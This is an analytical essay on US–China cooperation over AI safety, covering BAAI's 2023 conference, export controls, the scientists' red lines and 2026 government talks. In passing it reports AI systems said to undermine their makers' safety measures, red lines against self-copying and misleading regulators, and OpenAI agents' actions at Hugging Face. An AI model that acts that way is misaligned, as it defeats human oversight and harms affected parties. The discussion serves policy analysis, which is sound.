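NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the American press, attacked Altman's speech in *WHAT?* (2023), three days after he gave it. It asked why American engineers should cooperate with a country that censors the internet, sent Uyghurs to "reeducation" camps and wanted AI to reflect "socialist core values". It also interpreted the speech as an offer of knowledge to the Communist Party, though Altman had asked researchers for help.

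A serious objection to working together is that better alignment methods might give censors chatbots that are easier to control. Developers who use human feedback to train a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes can use the same procedure to make it refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. However, OpenAI had described its human feedback method in a public paper in 2022, and Chinese developers were already using it, so refusing to discuss loss of control with Chinese scientists would not make Chinese censorship any harder.

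The Daily Caller News Foundation, another conservative outlet, compared the speech with Altman's testimony to Congress a month earlier, when he warned of the "peril" of slowing American industry so much that China or somebody else moved ahead. The critics were right to notice that Altman stressed rivalry in Washington and partnership in Beijing, though a person can believe in both, as many people did about nuclear weapons. By June 2026 OpenAI was writing about "democratic AI" and banning ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that it linked to covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of these accounts.

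Another suspicion is that company leaders make these appearances for their own benefit. Tech Wire Asia, in *OpenAI reaches out to China for AI safety guidelines*, called Altman's trip a "global goodwill tour". The day before the Beijing talk, he had called for international regulation at an event in Seoul, ahead of a meeting with South Korea's president. A chief executive who meets with presidents has an unusual chance to shape the rules for his own industry. The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't make the argument for cooperation wrong. Hinton and Russell, who weren't selling a chatbot, gave similar warnings. A better test of a company leader is whether he offers anything that would require his company to give up money or secrets. The closest Altman came was a promise, with no date set, to open-source more models.

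Visitors have reason to be careful at BAAI because its ties to the state mean that anything they say there may reach the Chinese government, but those ties are a poor reason to stay away. Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also depend on the state, so a Western scientist who ruled out state-backed hosts would have almost nobody left to talk to. Knight and Singer want people with "proximity to government power" to take part, because researchers who can't influence officials can't do much about national policy. The sensible precaution is to say only what one would be happy for the government to hear, and a speech that journalists report already meets that condition.

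Another problem is that Huawei and iFlytek, which both sent speakers, were already on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of foreign bodies to which American exports need a licence. The department listed Huawei in May 2019 over alleged dealings with Iran. It listed iFlytek later that year, saying, according to Tech Wire Asia, that the company had helped the Chinese government watch Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Sharing a conference programme with these firms gave them no American technology, but it may have made them look more respectable. Because the accusation against iFlytek concerns human rights, a scientist has a good reason to refuse to share a platform with it, whatever the benefits for AI safety.

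The last objection is that China breaks its promises. Force Distance Times (2024), a newsletter critical of Beijing, predicted that China would trade "purported cooperation on AI safety" for easier access to American technology and data. It cited Covid-19, stolen Westinghouse reactor designs and false climate promises, and concluded that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed". A commentator for China-US Focus agreed in 2026 that AI makes intentions hard to verify, and added that each side first asks whether a joint project would help the other.

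This is a strong objection to trading concessions for promises, but a much weaker one to exchanging knowledge. Washington would lose a lot if it gave up chip controls in return for a pledge that China then broke. Scientists who only compare how they run tests give up nothing in return for a promise. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, therefore rejects any deal of "chips for safety". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would likewise keep export controls out of official talks and limit the talks to a non-negotiated exchange of technical practice. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this modest approach "AI safety in parallel".

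Some American conservatives have also come to support a version of this. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Townhall (2026) that the two countries should keep competing but agree on guardrails for weaponised and runaway AI. He thought Washington had lacked leverage in 2024 but could now bargain from strength.

### Whether safety knowledge strengthens a rival

The best-argued opposing case is about the size of the American lead in AI. According to *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, a smaller lead makes it more likely that China could use AI to threaten the United States and means more business for Chinese companies. The paper accuses Beijing of smuggling chips, copying American models through their outputs, and treating safety dialogues as another way to catch up. It doesn't oppose talks altogether,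 though, and recommends targeted ones under maximum pressure.

Smugglers don't need a safety conference, and no scientist who speaks at one can lift an export control. What remains is the possibility that safety knowledge itself narrows the gap. Whether that is a price worth paying depends on how dangerous people think AI is. Let h be the harm that a disaster in the rival's laboratory would do to one's own country, d the amount by which sharing a method lowers the chance of that disaster, and g the value of the lead one gives up. Sharing pays if

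d × h > g

Suppose h is 1,000, g is 2, and the method cuts the chance of disaster by a twentieth. For someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent, the low end of Hinton's estimate for extinction, d is 0.5 per cent and the benefit is 5, so sharing is worthwhile. For someone who puts it at 1 per cent, the benefit is 0.5, so the method should stay secret. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about China can still disagree about sharing. A method may also make a rival's product safe enough to sell widely, which raises g.

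The size of g varies a great deal between kinds of safety research, and Bucknall and colleagues tried to sort out these differences. They took four areas in which countries already cooperated or experts had urged them to, and asked whether cooperation in each would advance AI capabilities generally, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do damage.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage |
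|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system or its computing power | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if inspectors check only agreed claims | Possible, for example about chips and data-centre security | Possible through a hidden flaw in the checking tool |
| Protocols: written rules and good practice | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable by choice of topic | Not directly, but countries may bend standards to suit themselves |
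| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national facilities | Considerable |
| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Only indirectly | Possible through methods for drawing out hidden abilities | Likely in fields such as cyberattack | Small for shared test questions, larger for joint testing |

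They judged verification and protocols the less difficult areas and infrastructure and evaluations the harder ones, without advising anyone to avoid the harder ones.

Verification is easier to share because an inspector only confirms something that the other side has already claimed. Suppose a laboratory declares that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The run lasted 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. The most they could have done is

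10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵

An inspector who counts the chips and the days can confirm the claim without seeing the model, the training data or any code. But the inspector does see the building and its security, and would not learn about an undisclosed second data centre. Researchers can still study checking methods before any agreement to use them. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Bucknall and colleagues credit that experiment with helping to advance arms control.

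Evaluations are harder because finding the limits of a model's abilities often means finding ways to improve its performance. In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised one model's score on simple arithmetic problems from about 18 to about 79 per cent. Testers need techniques like this to find out whether a model could help make a nerve agent, and developers can use the same techniques in products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. This is a problem for the proposal in Wong (2026), *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, for a joint US-Chinese committee to write tests for power-seeking and hostile behaviour in AI agents.

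The paper's ratings are its authors' judgements, based on argument and example, and nobody measured how much a rival gained from a particular exchange. All 22 authors gave affiliations in Europe or North America. Two worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and so has a stake in the answer. The paper also leaves out the benefits of cooperation. A topic can be safe to share because it isn't very useful, and this may be nearly true of general protocols.

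Singer, one of the 22, has since proposed with Knight that the two countries share how they run evaluations but not what the tests contain. Under this proposal, the countries could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, or how to use one AI model to probe another. They could also compare safety rules for studies in secure laboratories that test whether people of varying skill make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance faster with an AI's help. They should not reveal the prompts that break a model's safeguards or the biological knowledge that would make its help dangerous. They could discuss filters and usage limits that sit outside the model, but no safeguards that require access to its inner workings.

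The line looks workable for tests. The main doubt is whether an expert can explain why one way of organising a red team works better without revealing what the team found. Singer also has some evidence that Chinese testers could contribute. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his own company's. If the two laboratories reached their results independently, neither would lose much by comparing procedures.

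The historical precedents are less convincing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. These locks don't make a bomb more powerful, whereas human feedback makes a chatbot better as well as safer. Knight and Singer also recall He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. China punished him and, they write, brought its rules closer to Western ones, "at least on paper". But gene-edited babies gave China no competitive advantage, so it gave up little by banning them.

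If model internals are off limits, so is most of what the Western speakers asked for in Beijing. The alignment research Altman wanted help with, Tegmark's interpretability work and the methods Hinton later proposed sharing all concern the inside of a model or how its makers train it. Much of this work is available in both countries anyway because researchers publish it. A team in Beijing can read Anthropic's work on neurons the day it appears, and a team in California can download the Peking University group's safe RLHF tools. What companies keep private mostly concerns their newest models, and they keep it from their American competitors too.

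### BAAI on the Entity List

The US government made working with BAAI itself much harder in 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the institute to its Entity List from 25 March and published the rule three days later, as *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The bureau said that BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

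The notice names no model, purchase or military project, and it accuses BAAI and the company jointly, so a reader can't tell which is supposed to have done what. The two seem to be connected, because one of BAAI's two listed addresses is on the same floor of the same building as the company's. The law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts that the government need not publish. The charge may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

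Anyone who wants to send BAAI an item covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. The rule also covers some goods made abroad with American technology. Getting off the list is harder than getting on it, because a committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them. The committee had listed ten companies in the Zhipu AI group that January, and Zhipu's chief executive had appeared on stage at BAAI's 2024 conference.

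BAAI replied that it was "shocked" and that the decision had no factual basis, and asked Washington to withdraw it (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also called itself a private non-profit. Cheng (2025) reports in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (China Daily) that the institute also cited its part in international dialogues on AI safety and its roughly 200 open models, which had been downloaded more than 600 million times.

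BAAI's release of free models doesn't refute the accusation, since an army can download them like anyone else. American officials can use the listing to make it harder for BAAI to buy chips and software, but they can't keep its published models from the Chinese military. The harm to safety work is uncertain. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The accusation was unrelated to the conference and came 21 months after Altman and the others spoke there.

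### What an American could say there now

An American may still give a public lecture at BAAI. The Bureau's *Entity List FAQs*, last updated in November 2025, confirm that companies may deal with a listed body, though any transaction carries a "Red Flag", a warning to check carefully. The licence rules cover goods, software and technology, including technical know-how, but not information that is already public. Under the federal regulation *§ 734.7 Published*, information counts as public once a speaker shares it without restriction at a conference open to interested members of the public. Slides sent in advance to the organisers of an open conference are also exempt.

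All five main Western speakers from 2023 could lawfully give the same talks today. Export rules depend on the information shared, not the speaker's nationality, so Hinton, who is British and Canadian, would be in the same position as Altman. A private conversation is riskier, because an engineer who explained an unpublished training method to a BAAI employee over dinner might need a licence, even if the dinner took place in California.

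Joint research is possible within limits. The FAQs exempt the results of fundamental research, provided that nobody restricts their publication, although data that goes into the project may still need a licence. A joint paper on how to measure deception in an open model would probably qualify, but a joint test of an unreleased American model with confidential results probably would not. A separate rule, *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List*, lets American participants release certain technology to listed bodies for writing technical standards. American export law is thus most permissive toward roughly the activity that Bucknall and colleagues found least risky, agreeing on written protocols.

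Institutions tend to be more cautious than the law requires. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, reviews lectures for organizations on the US Entity List and visits to them in advance, according to its *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*. Managers must approve any exception to its "general practice of declining", so a young researcher there would need a good reason to seek one.

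In March 2026, the handbook for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, linked to a sanctions search tool that covered many more institutions than the law required the conference to exclude. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that this shut out companies such as Huawei, and that a leading Chinese science association stopped accepting applications for funding in response. Within days the organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now bars only people and organisations on a Treasury list, and those affiliated with them, so BAAI's place on the separate Commerce list does not by itself exclude its researchers.

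Some Americans still speak at BAAI's conference. Two Turing Award winners, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie and the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, spoke at the opening of the eighth conference in June 2026, Barto by video link. According to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu, 2026), Diffie talked about AI and security and then held a public conversation with one of BAAI's AI security researchers.

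## What followed the conference

Chinese and Western scientists kept meeting about AI risk after June 2023, and speakers from BAAI's safety forum took part each time. It is much harder to show that the forum led to these meetings, because so few senior scientists in China talked publicly about losing control of AI that any later meeting on the subject would probably have invited much the same people.

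### The scientists' dialogues

Yao, Russell, Zhang Yaqin and Bengio convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yao, Russell and Zhang had all spoken at the Beijing conference four months earlier. But the British government's upcoming AI safety summit, which the scientists hoped to inform, is enough to explain the timing. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the announcement by FAR.AI, the research non-profit that organised the meeting, lists Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation as partners. The absence of BAAI and the conference from the announcement is weak evidence against a connection, since such announcements seldom explain where an idea came from.

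The second dialogue has a firmer link to the conference because BAAI co-hosted it, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Hinton, Yao and Bengio attended, as did Huang Tiejun, by then BAAI's chairman, and Zhang Hongjiang, his predecessor. The conference may well have given BAAI the contacts and confidence to co-host it, but FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) does not explain how the partnership began.

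The participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It should not unduly increase its own power and influence, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm. Finally, it should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other four lines. Those four depend on the fifth, because a test for self-copying is worthless if the system can hide the ability from its testers.

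The words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are imprecise. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have a specific figure, eight kilograms of plutonium, but the scientists in Beijing had no comparable measure.

On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. According to FAR.AI, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI does not name the officials or report any promises from them, and as an organiser it has an interest in describing the meeting favourably.

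At a public panel discussion in Beijing later that month, Zhang Hongjiang said he had heard that 95 per cent of research spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. He asked whether AI developers should spend 10 or 15 per cent on safety, since AI "may also lead to human extinction" (translated in Bit Wise, 2024, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*).

The signatures on the first three statements show which of the 2023 speakers stayed involved.

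| Took part in the June 2023 conference | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Zhang Yaqin | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Signed | Signed |
| Max Tegmark | Signed | No | No |
| Huang Tiejun | No | Signed | No |
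| Sam Altman | No | No | No |
| Yann LeCun | No | No | No |

Altman and LeCun, the two who worked for companies building large models, signed none of the statements. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice, but the American laboratories otherwise stayed away. Chinese companies were better represented, with the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance both signing the Beijing red lines. The companies closest to crossing those lines in 2024 were American, and they had mostly not endorsed them.

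The Venice statement gave some detail on what developers and governments should do. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which printed the text, developers would have to show the authorities in their own country that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines. Countries could enforce common standards by refusing access to their markets. Tegmark had proposed a similar burden of proof for developers in 2023, when he compared AI with medicines.

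For the fourth dialogue, in July 2025, the organisers moved to Shanghai and worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. BAAI had been on the US Entity List for four months, which may or may not explain the change of host. Hinton, Yao and Russell took part, and Hinton gave his keynote at the World AI Conference the day after the dialogue ended. The participants said that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the checking.

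### What became of the red lines

The phrase "red lines" has spread. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group recalls in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that in 2025 more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state asked the United Nations to set binding red lines for AI.

Companies' behaviour has changed much less. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. Zhipu's chief executive had endorsed the line against self-improvement less than three years earlier. The company may not be breaking its word, because the line allows improvement that people approve and help with. But a manager who signs off each training run could claim to have done both, so the line does not rule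 out much.

The line on cyberattacks has a similar weakness. Whether OpenAI's agents crossed it at Hugging Face depends on how much damage counts as serious.

### BAAI's later conferences

BAAI continued to attract well-known Western scientists. Bengio gave a keynote in June 2025, as did Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner at the University of Alberta who helped to found reinforcement learning. Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) lists four themes for that year: basic theory, applications, industrial innovation and sustainable development. It does not mention a safety forum, but it is mainly about the mayor's speech at the opening ceremony, so there could easily have been one. Diffie and Barto were the prominent Americans in 2026. Reports of the two openings name no head of an American AI company, so BAAI seems to have stopped attracting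 those executives.

Safety topics still featured at the 2026 conference. Will Knight's *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* (2026) describes sessions there on subjects ranging from recursive self-improvement to humanoid robots. In 2023, Tegmark had to explain to the same conference what recursive self-improvement was and why it worried him. By 2026, Chinese companies were trying to achieve it, so a session on it did not necessarily address its dangers.

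### Tegmark and Krueger in Washington

In April 2026, Tegmark and David Krueger appeared on a public panel on Capitol Hill with Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's State Council. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited all four. Tegmark and Krueger had also appeared together at Tsinghua the day before the 2023 conference. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript and dates the panel to 30 April. Other sources give 29 April, probably because it took place in the evening in Washington, when it was seven the next morning for the Chinese guests.

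This panel can be explained without the conference. Zeng had signed the pause letter, which Tegmark's institute published, before the conference, and he mentioned that he, Xue and Tegmark had all joined a later statement on superintelligence. Still, Tegmark's 2023 visit can only have helped him know whom to ask.

Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together effectively on AI. Xue said their efforts were "fragmented" and not effective enough because the risks are very uncertain, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics keeps the major AI countries apart. He also denied that the United States and China were in a two-way race, saying a new invention from elsewhere could upset the order.

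Zeng argued from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that AI with provable, complete safety may be impossible, which bears on Tegmark's plan for software with a mathematical proof of safety. Turing's argument works by contradiction. Suppose that a program D can inspect any other program and always determine correctly whether it will ever send out a secret password. An opponent could then write a program P that first runs D on P itself. P sends the password if D outputs "safe" and does nothing if D outputs "unsafe". D is wrong in both cases, so no such D can exist.

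Turing's result does not rule out Tegmark's plan, because the plan does not need a program that can decide whether any given program is safe. His computer would refuse to run any program without a valid proof of safety, so it would also reject some safe programs that nobody has managed to prove safe. Zeng's practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before making it stronger, does not depend on the theorem either. He also said that consensus was no longer enough and that the world needed concrete measures, which is a fair criticism of the statements he had been signing himself.

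American critics attacked the event. Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", and the Washington Post called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy in an editorial headline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. About two weeks later, Bessent said on television that the United States would discuss AI guardrails with China. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that both governments were considering putting AI on the agenda for President Trump's visit to Beijing, so there is no reason to credit Sanders for this.

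### Bletchley and Geneva

Wu Zhaohui, who had spoken at the 2023 conference, also led China's delegation to the British summit at Bletchley Park that November. He attended both because he was a senior science official responsible for AI, and the British would have invited China whether or not BAAI had held a conference. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which sets no limits on anyone but describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and best dealt with through cooperation.

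Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the two governments approached the meeting differently. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America, supported by technical ministries, and treated the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel on risk. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and started no project.

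Altman had asked for shared safety research a year before the Geneva talks. American officials ruled out any technical collaboration through the talks, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who runs the institution's China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" because each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

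In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each had its own reasons for the policy, so the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. That makes the pledge easy to keep, but also a poor guide to whether they could agree to give up an advantage.

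### The dialogue of 2026

On 19 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments. Trump was less keen, telling Fox News it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing. Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, citing the sudden jump in ability of Anthropic's Mythos model and the jumps he expected from OpenAI and Google. Hass likewise thought that AI's power to amplify cyberattacks was the issue driving both governments, and neither man traced the talks back to 2023.

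Officials held the first session in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The commerce ministry reported on it, whereas the foreign ministry had led in Geneva. A few days later, Xi's state visit to Washington produced a standing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a reposted news story, compares the two official texts. They match closely, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, wherever the Chinese text has AI. An American official who says "superintelligence" may therefore mean any AI, including a chatbot. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts told CBS that the working groups could help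 stop disputes from escalating.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the plan on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the governments expected to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. Exchanging test methods is close to what Singer and Knight had recommended, provided that officials share their procedures but not the test contents.

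The alert channel could prevent the misunderstanding that Xiao Qian worried about, in which a government mistakes a runaway agent for an attack. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The United States and the Soviet Union settled such questions in a 1971 agreement, which obliged each to notify the other at once of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Such incidents are fairly obvious, but break-ins by software happen every day, and officials would have to decide which ones require an alert.

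The governments would also have to learn of an incident before they could report it. If another laboratory's agents did to a Chinese bank what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, the company would probably notice before the US government. It would have to admit the failure to Washington, which would then have to admit it to Beijing. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had advised the US government to work closely with the leading developers on the talks, mainly for their technical knowledge. The incident channel is a second reason to work with them, since it can carry only what the companies report.

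Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But they disagreed on global regulation, which Trump rejected, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day. A day later Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Bessent gave the only detail, saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

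That would extend the 2024 nuclear pledge to other weapons, and it is the year's most substantial promise. It is also very vague, because "involved" could describe an officer who spends an hour on a decision or one who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds. Bessent described it on television, and China's short published record of the meeting adds little. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls again, to cover computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

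At the start of December the two countries had a dialogue, an incident channel and this understanding about the military. They had not explained how the channel worked. None of their announcements covered self-improvement, deception or the other abilities on the scientists' list. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's own organisation

In July 2026, before the World AI Conference, China also signed an agreement with 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The United States was not among them. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports the view that the organization is a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Xi opened the conference by promising developing countries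 5,000 training places over five years, and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning tool.

This has little in common with the inspectorate Altman had in mind when he mentioned the atomic agency. It attracts members by offering access to technology, and it cannot restrain the leading American laboratories. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another of DigiChina's specialists, calls it a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. She wants to see a broader range of countries sign up before she believes it is gaining ground. Its only connection with BAAI's conference is the general wish for more international cooperation, which Wu had also expressed in 2023.

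### How much the scientists changed

The best evidence that the scientists' warnings reached China's leaders is what those leaders now say. At the July conference, Xi made his first known reference to "loss of control" as a danger specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, jacquesthibs reports.

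The dialogues could have contributed through their participants, who met officials in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. Yao, Xue and Zeng also became leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, and the memo collects only encouraging quotations.

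Other parts of the government have expressed different views. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in September about his fears about AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, found no mention of human extinction in it. Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence campaigns that could disturb social stability, then about cyberattacks. In a second column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke reported that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and regarded calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, much as Chinese diplomats had in 2023. Arcesati adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, so Xi may not have meant what Hinton means.

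Lu offers a simpler explanation for the new tone. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most powerful systems as a distant problem, but they can't now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. If she is right, Chinese leaders would probably have adopted this tone without any dialogues, though perhaps later and in different words.

Hass has often heard, in and out of government, that unofficial meetings of this kind achieve little. For seven years he has taken part in one between Brookings and Tsinghua on AI and national security, which began well before the 2023 conference. His colleague David Edelman, of MIT, argues that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, while outsiders can explore where policies might overlap and governments remain free to ignore the result. Hass adds that progress comes in jumps after long stretches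 when nothing seems to happen. That may be true, but the same could be said in defense of a dialogue that never achieved anything. The deniability Edelman values also makes it harder to tell whether the meetings work, because an official who takes an idea from one has good reason not to mention where it came from.
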